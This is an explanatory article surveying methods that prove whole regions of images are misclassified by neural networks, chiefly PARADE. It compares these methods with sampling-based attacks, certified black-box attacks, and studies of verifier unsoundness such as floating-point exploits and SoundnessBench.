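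Several rival classes can cause the same problem. The algorithm as written shrinks the box in each round against the rival with the worst bound. Suppose the bounds fall short by 1.0 against one rival and by 0.9 against another, and different pixels are responsible. With c = 0.5, the next round may halve the first shortfall and leave the second unchanged, so the overall shortfall falls only from 1.0 to 0.9. For the same reason, a step with p = 0 proves the new box only against the rival it addressed, and the verifier still has to check the others in the next round.

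PARADE could also fail because the starting box was too large. On two of the digit networks, the initial shortfall was over 1,000 and the method did not converge. Dimitrov and colleagues conjecture that the depth and width of these networks let too much imprecision build up. To get around this, they first shrank all the limits equally until the shortfall was below 100, then ran PARADE on the smaller box.

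### Cutting out a polyhedron

A box can't follow a slanted boundary, so it leaves out many adversarial points near the boundary. PARADE's optional last step returns to the starting box and cuts off parts of it with planes. The result is a polyhedron that contains the proven box and is usually larger.

The natural cut keeps only the points where L is zero or more. In the example, that is the area on or above the line 8x₁ + 20x₂ = 13. But this line would slice a corner off the box that PARADE has already proven, whose lower left corner is at (0, 0.62). PARADE therefore moves the line down until it just touches that corner:

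8x₁ + 20x₂ ≥ 12.4.

This cut is not enough for a proof, because L is still slightly negative near the line. Dimitrov and colleagues tried repeating it, but after the first few rounds the new cuts were very similar to the old ones and progress almost stopped.

They solved this by adding cuts for every undecided ReLU, meaning one whose input can be either positive or negative. These cuts push the input towards having a single sign, as far as they can without removing any of the proven box. In the example, the second ReLU receives x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.38 in the proven box, so PARADE adds

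x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.38.

This shortens the ReLU's chord, and the verifier can now prove that the entire remaining region is adversarial. The final polygon has an area of about 0.52, compared with 0.38 for the box.

The extra step can take a lot of time. Minimising a linear function is trivial over a box, but over a polyhedron it requires solving a linear program, and the verifier must solve two for each undecided neuron. The average time rose from 114 seconds to 1,556 on the deepest digit network, but only from 404 to 610 on the largest CIFAR-10 network. The step isn't available for geometric changes, because it requires a verifier that loses precision only at the activation functions, and DeepG also loses precision when it encloses the transformed images.

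### Optimising the box directly

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, had already optimised the dimensions of a box directly, but for a defensive purpose. They looked for the largest box around an ordinary image in which the network keeps its correct answer. Earlier certificates allowed every pixel the same change ε. Liu and colleagues gave each pixel its own εⱼ and maximised

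Σⱼ log εⱼ, subject to: lower bound on the correct class's score − upper bound on each rival's score ≥ δ,

where δ is a small positive number. They turned the constraint into a penalty whose weight changes during the search (the augmented Lagrangian method), and followed the gradient of the bounds. At the end they multiplied all the εⱼ by 0.99 as often as necessary until the constraint held.

On a small digit network, with pixel values from −1 to 1, the average permitted change rose from 0.0295 when all pixels shared one limit to 0.0349 when each had its own. An increase of 18% in each of 784 dimensions multiplies the region's volume by about 10⁵⁶. On an adversarially trained network of the same shape, the average rose from 0.069 to 0.168. Liu and colleagues suggest that such networks ignore many irrelevant pixels, so those pixels can vary widely.

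They also said that repeatedly calculating bounds was a weakness of their method, and suggested searching with fast approximate bounds and using strict ones only at the end. PARADE does something similar. It finds each new box with an old bound, then checks it with a fresh one.

Dimitrov and colleagues adapted this method to find adversarial regions and compared it with PARADE on a digit network with eight layers of 200 neurons. Both methods started from the same boxes and took about 200 seconds per region. PARADE proved a region in all 84 cases, with a median size of 10¹⁸⁴ images. The adapted method succeeded in 76, with a median of 10⁴⁶. Over 784 pixels, these sizes average about 1.7 and 1.1 permitted values per pixel, so the large gap comes from a fairly small difference per pixel.

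The comparison clearly favours PARADE, but it covers only one network, and PARADE's developers ran it against a method that Liu and colleagues had designed for another task. Part of the gap may also come from the bounds rather than the search. Liu and colleagues' original method bounds the two scores separately, so it loses information when they rise and fall together, as interval arithmetic does.

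### Covering the region with many pieces

Another approach is to describe an output's preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to that output. If the output is "the target class wins" and the inputs are the permitted changes to an image of another class, the preimage is exactly the set of adversarial examples for that target. Finding it exactly is usually infeasible. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.

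*Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) tried to find every adversarial region of a small digit-classification network. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a set of linear inequalities, and together these sets describe all the inputs to which the network gives a certain answer. The paper found that all the inputs classified as "2" form one connected region, which includes altered images of 0, 4, 6, 8 and 9. But the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

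Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, cover as much of the preimage as possible with pieces proven to lie inside it. They start with the same kind of linear bound as PARADE and keep the part of the box where the bounds are positive for every rival, which is a polyhedron. They then split the box, as in branch and bound, and repeat this in each half. The pieces don't overlap, and the search can stop at any time with a valid result.

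In the two-input example, the first piece is the part that DeepPoly's first bound already proved. Its area is 0.55, about 77% of the true adversarial area of 0.72. After a split on the second ReLU, two pieces cover the whole adversarial set, which is more than either PARADE's box or its polygon covers.

For images, the number of pieces can grow quickly as the allowed pixel change increases. Zhang and colleagues tested a digit network with six layers of 100 neurons. They covered the correctly classified images instead of the adversarial ones. When each pixel could change by 0.07, they needed 247 pieces and 122 seconds to cover 75% of the preimage. At 0.08, the same coverage took 522 pieces and 306 seconds. At 0.09, they had covered only 16.5% with 733 pieces after 507 seconds. They estimated these percentages by sampling. The samples also guide the search and determine when it stops, but each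 piece is still proven.

Their figures aren't comparable with PARADE's because they measured coverage of a different set. A collection of pieces is useful for estimating what share of the permitted images the network gets wrong, while PARADE's box is a single list of pixel ranges that anyone can read, sample from or check with another verifier.

#### From PREMAP to larger networks

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to also compute an outer approximation of the preimage. This contains every input with the chosen output, so any input outside it is proven not to have that output. Better rules for choosing which input to split halved the computing time needed for the same precision.

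The original PREMAP still worked poorly on convolutional networks, the standard design for images, because they have many more neurons to split. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bounds and improved the choice of which neurons to split. The result, PREMAP2, runs at least ten times as fast on control tasks and can handle convolutional networks. The paper applied it to patch attacks, in which an attacker controls every pixel in a small part of the image, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. PREMAP2 finished three times as many of the harder patch problems within the time limit as PREMAP did.

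Other recent work gives up some certainty to keep the description short. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) looks for a set of pieces with a guarantee that holds only with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a region would not count as provably robust in Dimitrov and colleagues' sense, although the guarantee resembles that of randomized smoothing. By October 2026, researchers had also begun to enumerate pieces during training, as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* does for networks that certify the safety of control systems.

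#### Growing a region from its centre

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) works outwards from a point instead of inwards from a box. It starts at a point with the desired output and finds the nearest point without it. Every closer point has the desired output, so the distance between the two is the radius of a proven ball around the first. The method then moves the centre and repeats, either to find one large ball or to collect many that together cover more of the region. With the L-infinity distance, each "ball" is a cube.

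Carlini, Katz and colleagues used the same kind of search in 2017 to find the nearest adversarial example to an ordinary image. Chehade and colleagues also look for regions free of adversarial examples. But someone could instead start from an adversarial example and search for the nearest point that the network does not assign to the target class. Every point closer than that would be adversarial, a kind of certificate the 2017 proofs lacked.

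The exact search treats each ReLU as a yes-or-no choice, and Chehade and colleagues used it only on networks with fewer than 100 neurons. For digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers with 894 neurons, they first solved a smooth version of the problem and then made exact choices only for the neurons it left unclear. Each search took 1.3 seconds on digits, about eight times as fast as their exact baseline, and 6.0 seconds on CIFAR-10, about three times as fast. The faster method is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only if the other neurons keep the states that the smooth version gave them. If it returns a point slightly too far away, the ball is too large and may contain a violation. The reported errors were small, at most 0.004, but a strict proof would require checking each ball with a separate verifier, as PARADE does with each box.

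## What do proven regions show that sampled ones miss?

A list of successful attacks shows that a network fails at many separate points. A proven region also shows how far each pixel or angle can vary while the network keeps giving the wrong class. Dimitrov argues that testing with individual attacks loses this information, so the network may later fail in ways nobody has seen. How much a proof adds depends on how large the provable regions are, and on whether regions found by sampling contain points where the attack fails.

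### Changes to pixel values

Dimitrov and colleagues ran PARADE on three MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks, using the first 100 test images of each dataset and leaving out those each network already misclassified. For each network, they chose a limit on pixel changes at which ordinary attacks succeeded on some images but not all. The attacks fooled the networks on 109 of the 414 remaining images, often with more than one target class, giving 194 image-target pairs.

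PARADE proved a region for 193 of the 194 pairs. Uniform shrinking, the simpler method that moves all the limits of the box inwards by the same amount, proved one for 141. In PARADE's one failure, the starting box contained fewer than 1,000 images. The table gives the results for uniform shrinking in brackets.

| Network | Neurons | Limit per pixel | Regions proven | Median number of images | Average time |
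|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 0.045 | 53 of 53 (41) | 10¹²¹ (10²⁴) | 114 s (272 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.12 | 32 of 32 (31) | 10⁴⁹⁴ (10³³⁹) | 74 s (171 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.05 | 28 of 29 (15) | 10¹³⁷ (10⁹) | 880 s (1,933 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 0.006 | 44 of 44 (28) | 10⁴⁸⁶ (10³⁶⁰) | 113 s (238 s) |
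| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 36 of 36 (26) | 10⁵⁷³ (10³⁸⁰) | 404 s (479 s) |

PARADE takes 404 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, to find regions of about 10⁵⁷³ images, according to both the blog post and the results table in the version published by Dimitrov and colleagues. The paper's introduction gives about two minutes, which probably comes from the smaller CIFAR-10 network, where the regions took 113 seconds and had a median of 10⁴⁸⁶ images.

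These counts are less impressive than they sound, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the number of possible images multiplies with each one. A region of 10⁵⁷³ images allows each value about 1.5 levels on average. It must hold some values fixed, since two levels for every value would give 10⁹²⁵ images. At this network's limit of 0.008, an attacker can move each value by two brightness steps either way, which permits up to 10²¹⁴⁷ images. The regions for the small MNIST network contain fewer images, 10⁴⁹⁴, but allow each pixel about 4.3 levels, so they are less restrictive.

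A proven region that holds some pixel values fixed doesn't guarantee that the network would still misclassify the example after it was photographed. If noise moved every pixel value by one step, the image would leave the region. The network might still misclassify it, but the proof would no longer apply.

The limits of the box also show which pixels matter. In one region of 10²⁸⁴ images, the network classifies every version of a handwritten 5 as a 3. The pixels with the widest ranges all lie on the digit, and many background pixels near the edges can also vary a lot. Of the other pixels around the digit, some have narrow ranges and others have fairly wide ones. A narrow range is harder to interpret than a wide one, because it may mean that the misclassification depends on that pixel or just that the verifier's bounds were loose there.

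### Rotations, scaling and shifts

For geometric changes, Dimitrov and colleagues used nine combinations of network and transformations. The networks were trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training, because normally trained networks were more sensitive to these changes. Certified training also makes networks easier to verify, so the results may not carry over to normally trained networks.

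The baseline split the starting box into 16 to 40 pieces and verified them without shrinking them, while PARADE used two pieces and shrank each. Dimitrov and colleagues set the number of pieces so both methods took roughly the same time.

| Network and permitted changes | Regions proven by PARADE | Regions proven by splitting alone | Median number of images | PARADE's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
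| MNIST small: rotation 17°, scaling 18%, shearing | 51 of 54 | 10 | 10⁹⁶ to 10¹⁹⁵ | 774 s |
| MNIST small: scaling 20%, shift 1.7 pixels | 51 of 56 | 5 | 10⁷¹ to 10¹⁶⁰ | 521 s |
| MNIST small: scaling 20%, rotation 13°, contrast and brightness | 40 of 48 | 2 | 10⁷⁰ to 10⁴⁵⁵ | 370 s |
| MNIST large: rotation 10°, scaling 15%, shearing | 44 of 50 | 9 | 10⁷⁷ to 10²⁰⁵ | 835 s |
| MNIST large: scaling 20%, shift 1 pixel right and up | 42 of 46 | 2 | 10⁶⁴ to 10¹⁷⁴ | 441 s |
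| MNIST large: scaling 15%, rotation 9°, contrast and brightness | 46 of 52 | 2 | 10¹¹⁹ to 10⁵⁴⁵ | 537 s |
| CIFAR-10 small: rotation 2.5°, scaling 10%, shearing | 29 of 29 | 1 | 10⁵⁹⁹ to 10¹¹⁷³ | 1,369 s |
| CIFAR-10 small: scaling 10%, shift 1 pixel right and up | 32 of 32 | 1 | 10⁶⁶ to 10¹⁷⁴ | 954 s |
| CIFAR-10 small: scaling 5%, rotation 8°, contrast and brightness | 21 of 25 | 1 | 10⁵¹³ to 10²¹⁸⁷ | 1,481 s |

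In total, PARADE proved regions in 356 of 392 cases (91%), while splitting alone succeeded in 33. This is a much larger advantage than for pixel changes. Splitting alone keeps the whole starting box, so if the network classifies any part of that box correctly, the proof fails however precise the analysis is.

The image counts need even more caution for geometric changes. DeepG, the tool that handles these changes, encloses the transformed images in a polyhedron, and the table counts the images in that polyhedron. Most of them are not rotated or scaled versions of the original. An angle, a scale and a shear stored as 64-bit numbers have fewer than 10⁵⁸ combinations, so they could not produce 10⁵⁹⁹ different images. The proof covers the whole polyhedron, so the network does misclassify every image in it. But the range of angles and scales would be a more useful measure of the region's size,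 and the published tables don't give it.

### A direct comparison with sampling

Dimitrov and colleagues also compared PARADE with a sampling-based search, which they adapted from EOT, on the large MNIST network with rotation, scaling and shearing. The search looks for a large box of angles, scales and shears in which most randomly drawn transformations fool the network, and uses PGD to adjust the limits of the box. They counted a box as an empirically robust example if its adversariality was at least 90%.

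The search produced 24 such boxes, compared with PARADE's 44 proven regions in the same setting. The average adversariality of the 24 was 95.5%. Dimitrov and colleagues then tested a box with sides a tenth as long in the corner of each one closest to the original image. Adversariality was below 50% in 14 of the 24 corners, including nine where it was zero.

With three parameters, a corner like this takes up 0.1% of the box. Even if every draw in the corner failed, the overall score would drop by only 0.1 percentage points, so a high average is almost no evidence about the corner.

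The starting box in the two-input example has the same gap. The network gives the non-target class only in a small triangle at the lower left, so the box's adversariality is 95.8% and it would pass the 90% test. But a smaller box in that corner, with sides a tenth as long, has x₁ below 0.1 and x₂ below 0.325. The target's margin there is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is always below −0.07, so the network never gives the target class in the smaller box.

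PARADE's proven box leaves out the corner, where the sampled box includes inputs that aren't adversarial, but it also leaves out many inputs that are. PARADE removed an area of 0.37, about half of the starting box, and only 0.03 of that was outside the adversarial set.

#### How much the comparison proves

Dimitrov and colleagues chose the corner nearest the original image, where failures are most likely. The network classifies the original correctly, so its answer has to change somewhere between that image and the adversarial region. A search that rewards size and tolerates some failures will tend to push the box across this boundary. Checking that corner is a reasonable way to test whether adversariality is uniform, but the result doesn't mean that a typical corner is so bad. In ten of the 24 boxes, even this corner had an adversariality of at least 50%.

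They also designed the adapted search themselves, and an EOT specialist might have made a better one. In particular, the 90% threshold lets a tenth of each box fail. A stricter threshold would probably make the gaps smaller, but it could not rule them out, since a box with 99.9% adversariality could still fail everywhere in a corner of this size. The difference between 24 and 44 regions is weaker evidence, because it depends more on how well each search was tuned, and the paper doesn't compare the sizes of the two kinds of region.

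The gap matters little to an attacker who picks transformations at random, since about 95% of them work anyway. But an engineer who uses the sampled box to find the smallest rotation that fools the network may underestimate it, because the mildest transformations in the box are the most likely to fail.

#### Why this is not a certified turtle

PARADE's geometric results involve a different kind of attack from the 3D-printed turtle, so they aren't a proven version of it. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok altered the turtle's texture once, and that texture had to work from many viewpoints that the attacker didn't control. PARADE's geometric regions contain no altered texture. Apart from the extra images that DeepG's polyhedron encloses, they consist only of versions of the original digit or photograph made with the transformations in the table, such as rotation, shearing or a change in brightness.

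In symbols, with T for a set of transformations and t for the target class, the two claims are:

- Certified turtle: there is an altered image x′ such that c(τ(x′)) = t for every τ in T.
- PARADE's geometric region: there is a set of transformations R such that c(τ(x)) = t for every τ in R, where x is the original image.

The turtle's attacker has to find a texture that fools the network across a range of viewpoints chosen in advance, while PARADE starts with a fixed image and finds whatever range of transformations fools the network. PARADE's claim doesn't cover camera movements outside that range.

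Someone could probably use EOT to alter a digit and then DeepG to check the altered digit over a range of rotations. Dimitrov and colleagues don't report such an experiment, and it would still cover only a flat digital image, not a solid object in front of a camera.

### Do proven examples work better against randomized smoothing?

Dimitrov and colleagues also tested whether PARADE's examples are stronger against randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies. They measured an attack's strength by the radius around the attacked image within which the defence certifies the wrong class. By this measure, an attack with a radius of 0.6 is twice as strong as one with a radius of 0.3.

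They trained networks with the same designs as before, this time on noisy images, and ran PARADE with an L2 version of PGD. From each proven box they took the middle point, moved it back within the permitted distance of the original if necessary, and submitted it to the smoothed classifier. The table shows the average strength of the other attacks as a fraction of PARADE's.

| Network | Single attacks, mean | Single attacks, 95th percentile | Middle of the uniformly shrunk box |
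|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

PARADE's examples were therefore about two to six times as strong as the average single attack. An attacker who has run hundreds of attacks would choose a stronger-than-average one, but PARADE's examples were still 1.6 to 2.7 times as strong as the attack at the 95th percentile.

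The proof can't explain this advantage, because it covers the original network within a narrow box, and smoothing adds noise to every pixel. Dimitrov and colleagues trained the networks with noise of standard deviation 0.15, or about 38 brightness steps. Noise of that size would take practically every copy of the image outside a box that allows most pixels only a few steps. The researchers suggest that PARADE's examples do better because adversarial examples are denser around them. This is a plausible conjecture about points the proof doesn't cover.

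The results for uniform shrinking suggest where the advantage comes from. Moving both ends of every range inwards by the same amount leaves the middle of the box roughly in place, so the last column shows approximately what an attacker would gain by taking the midpoint of the sampled attacks. The midpoint usually beats the average single attack. PARADE's shrinking also moves the middle of the box, because it cuts away the side where the verifier's lower bound on the target's margin is worst. The extra strength may come from this shift towards a higher margin, which an attacker could perhaps achieve without proving anything.

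Several choices limit what the experiment can establish. All the attacks targeted the unsmoothed network. Salman and colleagues had published a method in 2019 that attacks the smoothed classifier directly, but Dimitrov and colleagues didn't compare PARADE with it, so we can't tell from these results whether PARADE improves on the best attack against smoothing. They also chose the noise level that maximised PARADE's strength and used it for the other attacks, because tuning it for each attack would have taken too much computation.

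For each image, they set the permitted distance to the smallest at which at least 10% of 500 attacks fooled the unsmoothed network. If that distance was more than 33% larger than the radius certified for the correct class, they considered the image robust and left it out. The comparison therefore applies only to images that were already fairly easy to attack.

### A guarantee about a random example

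PARADE needs the network's weights and a verifier that can handle the network. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs neither. Their attacker can only submit inputs and see the predicted class. Instead of a region in which every point is adversarial, the attacker looks for a noise distribution around some image x′ such that

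P( c(x′ + ε) ≠ y ) ≥ p.

Here ε is random noise, y is the true class and p is a success probability chosen in advance. Once the attacker has such a distribution, any new sample from it fools the network with probability at least p, and the attacker doesn't need to test it first.

The method resembles randomized smoothing with the roles reversed, and it works in three stages:

1. Find a starting point. One version moves the image so that a separate, pre-trained network extracts very different features from it, averaged over the noise. The other draws random images until one works, then repeatedly halves the distance to the original.
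2. Query the target with a batch of noisy copies, count the wrong answers, and calculate a lower confidence bound, q, on the probability of a wrong answer.
3. If q is above p, move x′ closer to the original and query again, until q is close to p.

A theorem tells the attacker how far each move can go. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the success probability stays at or above p after any move of length up to

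σ · ( Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p) ).

With σ = 0.25, q = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the attacker can move x′ by 0.26 without any new queries. The reasoning is the same as for a smoothing certificate.

#### What the attack achieved

Hong and colleagues compared their new attack with 16 existing black-box attacks on image classifiers. Blacklight, a defence that flags suspiciously similar queries, detected the existing attacks at least 99.9% of the time on ImageNet. It never detected the new attack, whose queries all contain fresh noise. One version of the new attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4% with about 148 queries per image, and the other reduced it to zero with about 603.

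Defences that add noise to the input also had little effect on the new attack. On ImageNet, such a defence reduced the average success rate of the existing attacks from 69% to 25%, but the new attack still succeeded 99% of the time. The new attack's results against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were less striking. Its better version reduced accuracy to 9.8% on one network and 0% on another, and several existing attacks did better on the first.

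The guarantee played only a small part in these comparisons. By default, Hong and colleagues set p to 10% and used batches of 50 queries. Ten wrong answers out of 50 are enough to certify 10% at 95% confidence. The attacker then keeps drawing and submitting samples until one works, as in an ordinary attack. Even if all 50 answers were wrong, the batch would certify only about 94%, so guarantees above that need larger batches.

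Hong and colleagues also tested stronger guarantees with more noise. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at p = 90%, with L2 distances converted to the typical change per pixel value.

| Noise (σ) | Test images with a certified attack | Typical change, including noise | Typical change to x′ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94.2% | 34 steps | 18 steps |
| 0.25 | 91.2% | 60 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.50 | 90.0% | 89 steps | 2 steps |

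With the noise included, the typical changes are far larger than the 8 steps that most attacks on CIFAR-10 allow. At the highest noise level, the attacker barely has to move the image, so the noise alone must cause most of the errors. The attack then mainly shows that the classifier can't cope with heavy random noise, which is much less surprising than sensitivity to tiny changes. Such heavy noise is also easy to detect. A detector that Hong and colleagues trained caught 99% of the attacked images at σ = 0.5, but fewer than 1% at the default of σ = 0.025.

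#### What the guarantee assumes

Like an EOT score, p is an average over one distribution. It comes with a confidence bound and a theorem about small moves, which EOT lacks, but it also doesn't show whether the failures follow a pattern. With p = 90%, the other 10% of samples may be scattered at random or may share a property that a defender could exploit.

The confidence level also depends on how many estimates the attacker makes. Hong and colleagues' formula covers one estimate and one move, but the search makes many estimates and stops when one is high enough. Suppose an attacker checks 20 distributions that all fall just short of p, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A fresh batch of queries after the search would avoid this problem, just as Cohen and colleagues use separate samples to choose the top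 class and to certify it. In practice the bounds seem to have held. Hong and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from each of four certified distributions, and the success rates met the guaranteed minimum every time.

The guarantee applies to the system that answered the queries, including its defences. Hong and colleagues trained a program to remove Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, the same level the attack used, and placed it in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack could still certify a 90% success rate for 88.3% of images, compared with 91.2% without it, but had to move x′ more than four times as far from the original. The attack succeeded because the attacker's queries went through the noise remover too. If the defender had installed it after the attacker finished querying, the certified probability would no longer have applied.

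## How far can such a proof be trusted?

PARADE returns a region only after a verifier has accepted it, so an error in the verifier becomes an error in the region. Such errors come from the way computers round numbers and from ordinary programming mistakes.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers are designed as if networks calculated with exact real numbers. Computers actually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps about seven digits. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order of the steps therefore affects the answer, and different programs and processors add up a network's terms in different orders.

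Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these small differences to produce false certificates. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the commercial solver Gurobi, using adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran each network with several standard implementations of its convolutional layers, on ordinary processors and on graphics processors. Rounding can change the predicted class only where the margin is almost zero, so the attack first creates such a case:

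1. Darken an image until MIPVerify's answer is about to change. At the chosen brightness it reports that the network is robust, but at a brightness factor lower by less than 10⁻⁷ it doesn't.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the permitted set with the smallest margin. In exact arithmetic, the network should only just classify this image correctly.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the margin when the real implementation runs. Stop when it gives a wrong class.

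The result is an adversarial example inside a region where MIPVerify had ruled one out. Each implementation has its own rounding errors, so the attacker has to repeat the last step for each one.

Jia and Rinard also prove that almost any network has images suitable for this attack. If the smallest margin is positive around one image and negative around another, it passes through every value in between as the first image gradually turns into the second, including values smaller than any rounding error.

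Most images are far from such a point, so an ordinary certificate is unlikely to be wrong for this reason. The danger is greater when an attacker can choose the input, and greater still when the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard obtained wrong results from CROWN by designing the network themselves. A company that accepts outside networks because they pass a verifier would be exposed to this attack.

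A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. DeepPoly, which PARADE uses for pixel changes, does this. This works for networks that add up their terms in the straightforward way, but Jia and Rinard note that nobody had yet studied how well it extends to faster methods such as Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors. Proofs for PARADE's optional polyhedra may also be more vulnerable to rounding errors than those for its boxes, because they depend on linear programs that Gurobi solves in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

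DeepPoly's imprecision gives some further protection against rounding errors. In the two-input example, PARADE's final box has a proven margin of 0.015, while the true smallest margin is 0.12. A rounding error of a millionth could not reverse that result. Where rounding does invalidate a certificate, the region probably contains only a few non-adversarial images, at its edge. An attacker would hardly notice them, but the claim that every image is adversarial would be false.

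### Programming mistakes

Mistakes in a verifier's code can have much larger effects, and are hard to detect on difficult problems. If only one tool can prove a claim and nobody can find a counterexample, there is nothing to compare the proof with. At the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported verifying every query in a set about vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound.

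In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by planting the counterexamples themselves. They trained small networks with two objectives. The first makes the network misclassify a chosen point near the edge of the permitted set. The target margin for the wrong class is only 0.01, because a larger margin would make the point easier to find. The second objective, adversarial training, makes the network classify the rest of the set correctly.

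These objectives conflict, and no planted point stayed hidden with ordinary adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues had to train on up to 300 recent attacks per image at every step, instead of only the latest one. They then discarded any case that AutoAttack or a very long PGD attack (1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps) could solve. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks with between 10 and 75 inputs each.

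A sound verifier should never report any of these cases as proven. The table counts the false proofs.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on how it splits the problem | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on how it splits the problem | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh neurons and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 (does not support the vision transformers) | None |
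| PyRAT | 0 (does not support the vision transformers) | None |

Zhou and colleagues traced the first two results to one mistake in auto_LiRPA, a software library that both tools used. Average pooling slides a small window across an image and keeps the average of each window. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library computed bounds for a different network from the one it was given. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

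Competitions depend on comparing tools to catch errors like the 19 wrong proofs from NNV in 2025, but agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT was not independent evidence.

A tool that passes this benchmark may still contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. No false proof appeared until they had made the bounds at least 26% too narrow or skipped at least 38% of the new pieces at each split, so smaller errors would have gone unnoticed on those networks. They didn't test the DeepPoly implementation that PARADE uses.

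Some verifiers write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check, which removes the need to trust the verifier's own code. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that this technique is specific to one verifier.

### Testing images from the region

A mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA could leave a supposedly adversarial region full of correctly classified images. This is easy to check, because the network should give the target class to every image in the region, and a single exception disproves the certificate. If 3,000 randomly drawn images all pass, the share of exceptions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This is enough to catch a gross error, but it doesn't replace the proof, because 0.1% of a region of 10⁵⁷³ images is still 10⁵⁷⁰ images.

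Random draws are also a poor way to find exceptions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. An early draft of the PARADE paper contains a good example. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples*, drew 100,000 random images from an unverified box around attacks on a handwritten digit and found no counterexample. When they searched around the worst point that an optimiser could find, they collected 4,601. (Some of these may be points where only the verifier's approximation failed, since their method collects both kinds.)

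A tester should therefore check the places where an exception is most likely. The verifier's final linear bound is lowest at one corner of the box, so that corner is worth testing first. The tester can also run PGD inside the region to lower the target class's margin. But PGD failed to find the points planted in SoundnessBench even after millions of steps. On the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, these points were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, with inputs drawn from a range of −1 to 1. An exception in a certified region could be just as hard to find.

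These tests should run on the same software and hardware as the deployed network, so that they also catch some rounding differences that a test on another machine would miss.

### What the proof leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the changes that someone has described mathematically. PARADE's geometric regions cover transformations calculated on a digital image, but not printer colours, lens blur or camera noise. The 2020 draft said that its regions could be used to produce real-world adversarial examples, but all its experiments were digital. The published version concludes more modestly that the regions are adversarial under a specified set of changes.

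Camera noise would also push almost any photograph outside a pixel region. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently had a 99% chance of staying within its certified range, the chance that all of them would do so is about 4 in 100 trillion.

A certified version of the 3D-printed turtle would need a mathematical model of rendering with proven bounds. This is fairly simple for a single pose, since the original attack's rendering formula is linear. For a range of poses, the verifier would need lower and upper bounds on every pixel that hold for every pose in the range, like those DeepG calculates for flat images.

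DeepG needs a limit on how fast a pixel can change as the image turns. Such a limit is hard to find for a solid object, because a tiny turn can replace shell with background at the edge of the turtle. The proof would also have to cover shadows, reflections, printing errors and camera noise. Each of these enlarges the region and makes the proof harder, and a verifier would still have to be able to handle the network.

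A proof about the network cannot show that real photographs of the turtle fall within the model's bounds. Someone would have to take photographs and check them against the bounds, so the overall claim would again depend partly on sampling. It would still be stronger than a success rate alone, because each photograph within the bounds would be certain to fool the network.

The certificate also applies to only one set of weights. If a developer retrains the network, the old proof does not cover the new network, even if both make the same mistakes. The developer can rerun the verifier on the old box, which takes far less work than searching for a new one.

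### A vast number and a tiny share

On the large CIFAR-10 network, PARADE's median region contains 10⁵⁷³ images. This is about one part in 10¹⁵⁷⁴ of the permitted set, in which each pixel value can take up to five levels.

Most handwritten digits have large black areas, and a black pixel can only become brighter. For the small convolutional MNIST network, with a limit of 0.12, the permitted set therefore contains between 10¹¹⁶⁹ and 10¹⁴⁰⁰ images. The median region contains 10⁴⁹⁴ images, which is at most one part in 10⁶⁷⁵ of that set.

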